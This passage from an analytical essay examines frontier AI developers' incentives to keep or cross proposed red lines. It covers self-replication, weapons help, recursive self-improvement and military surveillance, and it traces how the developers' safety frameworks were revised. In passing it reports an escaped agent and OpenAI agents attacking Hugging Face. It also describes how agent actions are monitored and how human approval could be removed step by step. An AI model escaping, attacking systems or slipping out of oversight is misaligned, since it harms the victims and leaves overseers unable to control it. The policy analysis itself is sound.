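Zuckerberg replied on 15 September that every laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to move at a safe pace on its own. He agreed about independent evaluators, calling them industry best practice. He also said that Meta had delayed Muse, its AI agent, by several months for safety work without asking anyone else to wait (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

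The two men had thus come to agree on testing but not on coordination, and their remaining disagreement was only partly about the probability of disaster. Zuckerberg argued that people will not use agents that disobey them, that companies are liable for the harm they cause, and that any laboratory which neglects alignment "will fall behind" (AFP, quoted in Hindustan Times, *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*). He was disputing the payoffs in the worked example. If crossing a red line loses customers, a developer does best to hold to it whatever its rivals do, and the line is redundant. Another escaped agent would be evidence about the danger, but would not by itself show whether customers and courts punish developers enough to deter them.

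His argument is strongest for failures that customers notice, and the Muse delay is evidence that a developer will wait months to avoid them. It is much weaker for help with biological weapons, because a terrorist who gets that help would not complain about the product. Liability is also an inadequate incentive if the damage exceeds what the company can pay.

Zuckerberg had also written in early August that any policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead. He can consistently accept a delay of several months that Meta chooses and reject a one-month delay that a government imposes if he trusts developers to judge when waiting is worthwhile. But each developer then acts on its own estimate, the condition that produces the unilateralist's curse.

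Forecasters have also disagreed about what developers' conduct shows. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that those who expected early government restrictions took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived, while others, who expected restrictions to come late, argued that voluntary restraint would substitute for state action.

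Researchers remained divided after the incidents. Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in early October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of these, 30% thought it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33% thought it somewhat plausible and 8% not at all plausible. The sample is small, and no earlier survey asked the same question, so the results cannot show whether researchers' views had moved closer together.

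Even real convergence in developers' risk estimates might not be enough to prevent a crossing. Suppose that in the model of the curse, four of five developers come to share an accurate estimate and hold back, while the fifth keeps its own independent error. The probability that someone wrongly crosses falls from 58% to 16%, and all of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer.

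## The argument that careful developers must stay at the frontier

In most of the models and games described so far, a developer that fears a catastrophe more has more reason to hold back. Some developers draw the opposite conclusion, arguing that somebody will build very powerful AI whatever they do, so the people who worry about it most should be among the builders. They say they must therefore stay at what the industry calls the *frontier*, among the companies with the most capable models.

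### From OpenAI's charter to the "Race to the Top"

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an early version of the argument. OpenAI wrote that policy work and safety advocacy alone were not enough to shape the effects of advanced AI, so it had to be at the cutting edge itself. It also promised that if a careful project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and help it instead.

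Several of Anthropic's founders led the training of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, before they set up a competitor. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives their main reason, which is that safety research needs large models. The worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and some safety methods do not work on small models. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce convincing evidence of the danger. Anthropic added that researchers who want to study a model's inner workings or retrain it have to develop such systems in-house, because access to somebody else's model is not enough.

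Anthropic acknowledged that safety-minded research might speed up the arrival of dangerous technology, but also that too much caution would leave the most careful researchers studying outdated systems. It had trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began releasing Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. The company also allowed that nobody may be able to make advanced AI safe, in which case its job would be to prove this and press for a halt.

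Dario Amodei has since put more weight on influence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company shows that careful practices are possible and market pressure makes others copy them. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He denies that the phrase means rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

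Amodei also has a geopolitical reason. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Anthropic calls its whole position "a calculated bet" in a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted.

### What has to be true

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that if a careful developer left the frontier, a less careful rival would take its place. The second is that being at the frontier gives the careful developer influence over the others. The third is that its presence does more good by improving safety than harm by speeding up the race.

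On the first condition, CNA's *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* reported the company's view that a pause by one developer would mainly change who leads. This is plausible if, as Amodei says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if the leader stops and the next company is three months behind, the frontier also does not advance for about three months. The new leader may then feel less pressure too. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. If so, either company's departure would remove the other's closest competitor. In the race model by Armstrong and his co-authors, fewer teams usually means more precaution.

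The second condition depends on who the replacement would be. The argument is most persuasive when the alternative is a reckless company or an authoritarian state, but Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind American ones, so OpenAI would be Anthropic's immediate replacement. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), infers that Amodei lost confidence in Sam Altman's judgement while working for him. That may be so, but a company's opinion of its main competitor is weak evidence of which is more careful.

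The third condition justifies less than its proponents usually want. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. In the critical commentary *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as a reason not to run both races at once. The research argument has the same limit, since safety researchers need very capable models but not necessarily the most capable one. They might not even need to work for a developer if outside evaluators had the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised such access, but according to thezvi, evaluators have received less, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

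Amodei accepts that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which is the drawback the fourth condition is about. Neither of his essays estimates how large this effect is, and *Core views on AI safety* doesn't either.

### How a small acceleration reverses the answer

RogerDearnaley illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose a careful developer thinks things have about an 80% chance of going well if it builds powerful AI quickly, but only about a 60% chance if anyone else in the race builds it instead. By that developer's estimate, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

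His comparison ignores that the careful developer may not win and that its presence may shorten the race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has a one-in-four chance of finishing first. If it stays out, the risk of catastrophe is 40%. If it takes part, the risk is 20% if it wins and 40% if it doesn't, or 35% overall. Taking part therefore cuts the risk by five percentage points.

Now suppose that each month the careful developer takes off the race removes a month of safety work and adds one percentage point to the risk, whoever wins. If its participation brings powerful AI forward by three months, the risk is 38%, and taking part is still worthwhile. At six months, the risk is 41%, and the world would be safer if the careful developer had stayed out. The break-even point is five months.

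The break-even point is higher if the careful developer also influences its rivals. If its example cut the danger from them from 40% to 36%, the risk before any acceleration would be 32%, and taking part would be worthwhile up to eight months of acceleration. But if safety research were more valuable, so that a year of it removed almost two-thirds of the later danger, as in Gan's simulation, the break-even point without any influence on rivals would be only about two months.

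Amodei argues for slowing down because he believes that an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, which makes acceleration look harmful. But he also thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. If only time spent with capable models is useful, then a company that sped up the field in its early years wasted little useful time. This defence applies better to Anthropic's past than to its present, and it doesn't account for the time that governments need to prepare.

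### Fear as a reason to go forward

Under the frontier argument, the worse a careful developer thinks a catastrophe would be, the more reason it has to build. With a three-month acceleration, the developer believes that taking part lowers the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points. If it rates the harm of a catastrophe at 100, taking part reduces the expected harm by 2. If it rates the harm at 1,000, the reduction is 20. Many supporters of red lines expect the opposite, that a more frightened developer will be more restrained, as in the worked example with two developers.

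A developer can also easily believe that it is the careful one, and several can believe this at once. Suppose that five developers each expect their own entry to reduce the risk by five points through better safety and raise it by three through acceleration. If they are in fact equally careful, it makes no difference who wins, so the expected safety benefits don't occur but the acceleration does. Together they bring powerful AI forward by 15 months and raise the risk from 40% to 55%, although each joined in order to lower it. This resembles the unilateralist's curse, except that the developers misjudge themselves as well as the technology.

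The frontier argument can push a developer towards a red line, most clearly the Beijing scientists' ban on self-improvement without human approval. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report from June 2026, describes the company handing a growing share of AI development to AI systems, a trend that could end with a system that designs its own successor unaided. Amodei considers this process so dangerous that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all", and says that it has begun at Anthropic and elsewhere. People still direct the work at Anthropic, so the company has not crossed the red line. But if a developer expected a less careful rival to remove human approval, the frontier argument would give that developer a safety reason to remove it first.

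One commenter in a discussion of the report *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost* rejects this step. The commenter argues that racing to self-improvement without having solved alignment would kill everyone, so a company that does it cannot use worse actors as an excuse, because it is now one of them. This objection is decisive if disaster is nearly certain whoever wins, but much weaker if the careful developer would halve the risk, as in the example.

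### Whether the careful have changed the others

The best evidence for influence is that rivals have adopted similar policies. In March 2023 Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly to developing models above a certain level of capability only if it could meet safety standards. By December 2024, Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, described such "if-then commitments" as a general practice among AI companies. He said they were often vague and thinly justified, but defended them as first versions that companies could improve. The sequence fits Amodei's account, though companies may also have written these policies to satisfy governments or customers. Influence can also weaken safety policies. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause, and a rival that copies a leader's commitments can also follow it in abandoning them.

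A faster response came in September 2026, when Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators. Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. OpenAI also had its own reasons to accept scrutiny, since its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. Governments were harder to persuade. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to exclude China from AI governance.

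Anthropic's own history is evidence against this argument. OpenAI set out to be the careful developer at the frontier, and people who had built its models then founded Anthropic on much the same reasoning. This created another strong competitor, as one would expect if each group trusts itself more than the one before it. According to *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. The company later released models that it described as advancing the frontier, beginning with Claude 3 Opus, without clearly acknowledging a change of policy.

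Releases also continued after Amodei called for a slower pace. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, lists Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after his first essay, and two more models on 9 November. These dates cannot show whether the industry would have moved more slowly without Anthropic, which the fourth condition depends on.

The sharpest criticism concerns motive. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on *Core views on AI safety*, Matuschak found no discussion of the incentives of founders, funders or employees, all of whom would face great pressure to accelerate. Investors would want a company to stay at the frontier even without the safety argument, so the company's acceptance of that argument is little evidence of its motives. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic says AI can build itself, asks rivals to slow down*, David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, more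 bluntly accused Anthropic of warning that AI could end humanity and then racing ahead anyway.

Defenders can point to cases where caution cost money. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. In November he announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional employees were moving to safety projects. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company ever saw the original training date. That is a fair objection to the delay, but it applies less to Mythos, a finished model that earned less than it could have. Such sacrifices suggest that the company's concern is sincere, but they do not show that its presence at the frontier makes the world safer,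 because a sincere developer can still speed up a race.

### If a red line bound the rival too

The argument for staying at the frontier assumes that somebody else will cross the red line anyway, which would be false if the line reliably stopped every rival. Some invented numbers can illustrate how reliable it would need to be. Suppose the line prohibits building the dangerous system at all, and there is no risk of catastrophe if everyone holds back. A careful developer that crosses alone creates a 20% risk. If its rival crosses, the risk is 40% if the careful developer holds back and 38% if it crosses too. A developer that cares only about preventing catastrophe should therefore hold back unless it is more than about 91% sure that its rival will cross.

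The frontier argument implies that developers face an assurance game, in which each would cooperate if it expected the others to, and that cooperation requires very little trust. An agreement among developers that sincerely hold the argument could be self-enforcing, even with imperfect inspection. A developer that also wanted profit or prestige would need more assurance that the others would comply.

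Anthropic accepts part of this conclusion. *Anthropic calls for global coordination to pause frontier AI development* (Sevinc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. OpenAI's position that month was that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab should decide the pace (Chan and O'Brien, 2026, *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*). Outlook Business also quotes Gary Marcus, an AI researcher at New York University, as saying that Anthropic wants people to discuss an option it does not plan to take. The offer does require little of Anthropic as long as nobody can meet its terms, which include participation by well-resourced developers in several countries and a way to verify that each has stopped. CFR's *Why Anthropic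 is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* describes this as an extremely complex form of arms control.

A national law would remove the threat of being overtaken by a less careful rival only for rivals at home. Amodei's November 2026 proposals include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a powerful new model to build its successor. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers did not slow down, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last two to six generations of models. An American developer could then argue again that a less careful rival was about to overtake it.

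Amodei has reasons beyond competition from rivals for opposing a complete halt. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. A worldwide ban would address only the first reason. In the example, a developer that thought the benefits outweighed a 20% risk of catastrophe would cross the red line even if it were certain that everyone else would hold back. thezvi has asked Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumes that he would not. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei's position is closer to limiting the speed of development.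 He promises to stop if he ever concludes that safe development is impossible, and the company itself would judge when that point had come.

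## Which red lines a developer gains by crossing

A developer's incentive to cross a red line also depends on what it would gain, whether or not a rival is about to cross. Some red lines prohibit things that no company could sell, while others prohibit things that customers or governments are asking for.

### The private rule and the social rule

Let G be the developer's gain from crossing a line and p the probability that crossing causes a catastrophe. A developer that cares only about its own money follows the private rule, and the world would want it to follow the social rule:

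- Private rule: refrain if G is less than p × private loss.
- Social rule: refrain if G is less than p × social loss.

The two rules would agree if the developer had to pay for everything it destroyed, but a firm cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call someone who cannot pay a court's award "judgment proof", and Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this affects behaviour. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million may build a nuclear power station that could cause billions in losses, because the company itself can lose at most $100 million.

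Suppose that a step in AI development has a 0.5% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm, and that the firm taking it is worth $1 trillion. The firm can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is $5 billion, while society's is $50 billion. If the step would earn the firm an amount between those figures, the firm can expect to profit even though the expected harm to society is greater than the gain. If the harm were $100 trillion, society's expected loss would rise to $500 billion, but the firm's would still be $5 billion. Once the harm exceeds the firm's value, evidence that a catastrophe would be even worse doesn't change the firm's calculation. This limit applies only to money, not to executives' fear for their own lives.

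Shavell distinguishes deciding whether to do something risky from deciding how carefully to do it. The cap distorts both decisions. Suppose a $10 billion safeguard would cut the chance of disaster in the example from 0.5% to 0.1%. It would save the world an expected $40 billion but the firm only $4 billion, so the firm would not buy it. A negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took too little care, improves the incentive slightly. The safeguard would then free the firm from all liability, which is worth $5 billion to the firm but is still less than the safeguard costs.

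Compulsory insurance would close the gap in principle, because a fair premium would equal the full expected social loss of $50 billion. But no insurer could cover $10 trillion. Shavell (2005) considers requiring a minimum level of assets, which would not help much if even a trillion-dollar company is too small to cover the loss. Safety regulation can force a firm to take care, but Shavell pointed out in an earlier paper that a firm that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk, and so does too much of the risky activity. A red line that prohibits the activity itself avoids this problem.

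### From self-replication to impersonation

A developer gains almost nothing if its model copies itself onto a stranger's computers, because nobody pays for such a model. The developer may lose its most valuable asset and could face lawsuits, so even a capped private loss is enough to deter a deliberate crossing. An accidental crossing is much more likely. Agents are more useful when they can work for days unsupervised, with passwords and access to outside computers, than when they are confined to a sealed environment, but these freedoms also make escape easier. The developer is still tempted to save on precautions, even though it wants to avoid an escape.

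Whether developers gain by crossing this line also depends on its wording. The World Economic Forum article's version prohibits the act of systems autonomously copying themselves. The example in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* prohibits developing systems "capable of" replicating without authorisation. The first version serves developers' private interest, but the second works against it, because a model needs to write software, rent servers and move files to replicate, and developers sell all of those skills.

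Developers earn almost nothing directly from helping with biological and chemical weapons, because terrorists are a tiny market. They make money by answering legitimate questions about biology and chemistry. A model that refuses too many of these questions annoys paying researchers, and better safeguards cost money and delay releases. The World Economic Forum article adds that this red line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intentions and existing knowledge. A developer can therefore persuade itself that a lucrative model doesn't cross the line. Developers who do cross it are usually careless, and the people who would die in an attack bear most of the loss.

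The incentive is weaker still when a developer releases *open weights*, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, for anyone to download. The developer gains users and influence, but others can remove the model's refusals, and the developer can't see what they do with it or take it back. Victims of an attack might never learn which model the attacker used. If they could identify it only one time in ten, the expected private loss in the example would fall from $5 billion to $500 million. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers has more reason to be careful, because it can block suspicious users and its records could be used against it in court. A developer that releases open weights does so deliberately, even though it doesn't intend the attack.

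Offensive cyber capability has many legitimate buyers, because defenders need the same skill to find flaws and fix them as attackers need to find them. The Global Call's example allows for these buyers by prohibiting only the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. One threshold it gives for such agents is the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws faster than defenders can fix them. A developer cannot judge from its own tests whether an agent meets this threshold, because that depends on how quickly everyone else repairs their software.

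Developers' self-interest probably protects better against cyberattacks than against weapons advice. A company whose systems an agent has broken into is an identifiable victim that can sue, and in many cases the developer could pay for the damage. The cap on the developer's losses matters mainly for attacks on power grids or banks. Developers can cross this red line deliberately, by releasing a dangerous model, or accidentally, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

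AI that poses as a human could do a great deal of harm without causing a catastrophe, so fear of catastrophe gives a developer no reason to prevent it. Companies that use AI for sales calls, companionship or political messages may gain when people think they are dealing with a person, and the developer gains a customer. The loss is spread over many people who are misled or defrauded. The developer could afford to compensate them, but usually won't have to, because few would find it worthwhile to sue. The red line is easy to comply with, however, since the Global Call's example requires only that the system disclose that it is an AI.

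### AI that improves AI

Developers openly plan to approach one proposed red line, the limit on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors. The Information called an AI that can do research to improve itself the "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. A developer with such an AI could run thousands of copies of its best researcher, and each improvement would speed up the next.

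In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In mid-August, agents in its research organisation were putting in 3.1 workdays of effort for each human workday. OpenAI expects this work to make AI cheaper and help with safety, because an automated researcher could also study alignment.

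Anthropic announced later that month that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leads" is the second-highest level, at which the AI does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached full autonomy in any area Anthropic measured.

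Neither company has announced a plan to cross the line as the Global Call words it. The Global Call's example covers systems that can significantly improve themselves "without explicit human authorization", whereas OpenAI says its automated researcher will work under human supervision. The IDAIS scientists' statement is stricter because it requires human approval *and assistance*. An automated researcher that waited for a person to approve its plan and then built its successor unaided would comply with the Global Call's wording but violate the IDAIS statement. Current agents still need assistance. At OpenAI, somebody had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

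How much a developer gives up by keeping this line depends on what counts as authorisation. If one signature at the start of a months-long project is enough, the developer gives up almost nothing, but the line also changes almost nothing. If a person has to approve every significant change, the developer could give up a great deal. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time in August. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review. The most serious, about 50, go to a person. People at Anthropic have plainly authorised the work as a whole, but they cannot have considered more than a tiny fraction of the individual steps.

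According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that people's ability to review it now limits the company's progress. As AI improves and speeds up the rest of the work, the temptation to drop human approval grows. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project takes 100 days, 20 of which people spend on checks and approvals. Dropping the checks would shorten it by a fifth. If AI then does the other 80 days of work in 8, the project takes 28 days, and dropping the checks would shorten it by more than two-thirds.

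The possible loss is also very large, because losing control of AI systems could ruin the developer too. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warned that full recursive self-improvement might make people more likely to lose control of these systems. OpenAI concedes that it does not yet know how to reach that point safely. It says it will slow down or stop if the risk becomes unacceptable, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something it should pursue.

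Even so, the cap leaves a wide gap between the two rules. Suppose that removing human approval would earn the trillion-dollar firm $100 billion, and that a loss of control would again cost the world $10 trillion. The firm should then refrain if the risk exceeds 1% under the social rule, but only if it exceeds 10% under the private rule. Nobody can currently measure the risk well enough to say whether it is above or below either figure, and the firm making the estimate stands to gain from a low one.

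Raj reports that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development in a sample week in July went to safety, or about 12% of what its AI-driven research used. The IDAIS scientists had asked developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety. The figures aren't directly comparable, since safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing power. Anthropic's figures are consistent with Shavell's prediction of too little care, but they would also fit a company that disagrees with the scientists about what safety requires.

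Another difficulty is that restricting one model can shift research to others, as OpenAI's records show. On 7 August, the company restricted work on Astra because of evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the computing power it used for training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but researchers moved much of their work to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. This shift makes a restriction less expensive for the developer, because its chips don't sit idle. It also means that a red line covering only the most capable model might redirect self-improvement research without slowing it much.

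A developer would probably choose to cross this line, though perhaps never in a single decision. It could automate one kind of task after another, each time arguing plausibly that people were still in charge. Self-interest discourages a reckless leap that nobody at the company thinks they can control, but it does little to prevent the gradual removal of human approval, which is also the more profitable way to cross.

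### Surveillance and autonomous weapons

Governments are usually the customers for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The people harmed have no contract with the developer and often cannot sue it. The developer's own losses are mostly damage to its reputation and the departure of staff who object. It usually crosses these lines by choice, when it agrees to a sale or drops a restriction.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that analysed drone footage, Google pledged not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. The pledge was voluntary, and Google removed it from its published AI principles in February 2025. Its executives cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead.

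Anthropic kept two similar limits and was worse off for it. The company had a $200 million contract with the US defence department, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that it was the first frontier developer to put models on the government's classified networks. In September 2025 the department insisted on being able to use Claude for all lawful purposes. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

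The department did not accept this. On 27 February 2026, Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. Built In quotes Hegseth's order that no military contractor may do any business with the company. The formal "supply chain risk" designation in March was narrower, barring contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reported that Anthropic has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in lost business. That is many times the value of the original contract.

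Anthropic's rivals did not join its refusal. Within hours of the February announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to supply the department's classified network. Sam Altman said that the department had accepted human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance. The department had rejected Anthropic's terms, so either OpenAI's were looser or the dispute was about more than the terms. The Global Call's organisers report that more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their companies to uphold the same limits as Anthropic.

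In August, Judge Rita Lin in California found some support for the second explanation when she struck down one of two designations, writing that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic for its 'arrogance'" (Fortune, 2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a different law. According to National Law Review, the majority treated Anthropic's training of Claude to refuse certain tasks as a way of manipulating the product, whatever the company's motive. If that reading stands, the US government can exclude a supplier for building a red line into its model.

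Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

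The dispute is good evidence that a developer will sometimes hold a line at great expense. Anthropic may have recovered part of the cost through its reputation with customers and recruits, but it could hardly have counted on that in advance. Its limits were also narrower than the proposed red lines. Its surveillance limit protected only Americans, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* reported that Amodei argued against autonomous weapons partly because current systems are not reliable enough. That reason would disappear if the systems improved, whereas a red line is supposed to hold whatever the benefit of crossing it.

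Most proposals for red lines rely on governments to enforce them. In this case, a government was the customer that wanted the restrictions removed, and it punished the company for keeping them. An international agreement would have to bind states, because a developer that promised to respect a red line would still face a buyer able to make keeping that promise worse for the company than breaking it.

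### How far private interest protects each line

The table runs from the best-protected line to the worst. The order is a judgement about incentives, and reasonable people could swap neighbouring rows.

| Red line | Who gains from a crossing | Who bears most of the loss | Choice or accident | Protection from the developer's own interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Almost nobody | The developer at first, then potentially everyone | Accident | Strong against deliberate crossing, weaker for costly precautions |
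| Offensive cyber capability | Developers, through sales and wider use; attackers | Companies and users of public services | Either | Moderate where victims can sue, weak for attacks on infrastructure |
| Help with biological and chemical weapons, from a model on the developer's servers | Developers, through cheaper safeguards and fewer refusals; attackers | The public | Mostly carelessness | Moderate |
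| The same help, from open weights | Developers, through users and influence; attackers | The public | A chosen release, with unintended harm | Weak |
| AI that improves AI without human approval | Developers, perhaps enormously | Everyone, including the developer | A series of small choices | Strong against an obviously reckless leap, weak against gradual crossing |
| Posing as a human | Companies that use the AI, and their suppliers | The people deceived | Mostly choice | Weak, though holding is cheap |
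| Mass surveillance | Governments, and developers with contracts | The people watched | Choice | Very weak, and negative if the customer punishes refusal |
| Autonomous weapons | Armed forces, and developers with contracts | People in war zones | Choice | Very weak, and negative if the customer punishes refusal |

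## How developers revised their own safety commitments

The leading developers have already set themselves limits that resemble red lines. These limits appear in *safety frameworks*, policies in which a developer names the capabilities it considers dangerous and states what safeguards it will apply to a model that has them. Developers wrote the first frameworks before any law or treaty required them, so the history of those commitments tests whether self-interest is enough to keep such limits in place.

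If self-interest enforces red lines, developers should apply the promised safeguards when a model reaches a threshold, and mostly revise thresholds that were badly drawn. If competition matters more, the frameworks should loosen as models get close to a threshold, and developers should cite their rivals as a reason. The timing of a revision isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, because a developer also tends to discover that a threshold is vague only when a model comes near it. The content of the new rule is more informative, because a developer that has learned from a flaw in the old rule should write a better one, while a developer under competitive pressure should write one that depends on what its rivals do.

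At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which provide a common standard for comparing their safety frameworks. The companies promised to publish these frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a breach, but the text made no exception for a company with a careless rival.

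### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming British government guidance, Anthropic said that perhaps the policy's most notable promise was to pause the scaling of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures. The company grouped those procedures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 was stricter, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

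Some of the first thresholds were poor. A model reached Anthropic's autonomy threshold if it passed at least half of a list of tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as a pass. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank critique, objected that this was hard to translate into a level of risk to society. In October 2024 Anthropic turned the threshold into a checkpoint that led to more testing but not automatically to ASL-3, because it had decided that such abilities did not require those safeguards.

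Anthropic also admitted to some small breaches. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and in other tests it had not used some standard techniques for drawing out a model's abilities (Anthropic, 2026). It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that the old one led to rushed tests. Most of these changes made the policy easier to follow, but they are also what one would expect from a company correcting a first draft. Anthropic kept its pledge not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, and added a threshold for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

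In May 2025 the policy worked much as its supporters had hoped. Anthropic's models had gained so much biological knowledge that quick tests could no longer show that the risk was low, but could not show that it was high either. The company applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. These included classifiers, separate programs that screen questions and answers for material on chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing it to develop them and describes the burden on its operations as reasonable.

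That same month, however, Anthropic made the ASL-3 security standard less demanding. The threats it covered had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and now excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that a terrorist was more likely to get around the safeguards on a public model than to obtain a stolen copy, and that few employees could steal one. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic removed a difficult requirement just as it was about to apply.

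### The condition about a lead

By early 2026 Anthropic was close to a harder threshold. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

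Version 3.0, which took effect two weeks later, dropped the unconditional commitment. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to meeting the industry standard on its own. The two can differ greatly. For example, if AI could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic would recommend security against even well-resourced attackers, roughly the fourth of RAND's five levels. Its own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses.

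A promise to delay survives in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July. It applies to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research, and it covers two situations:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
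- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

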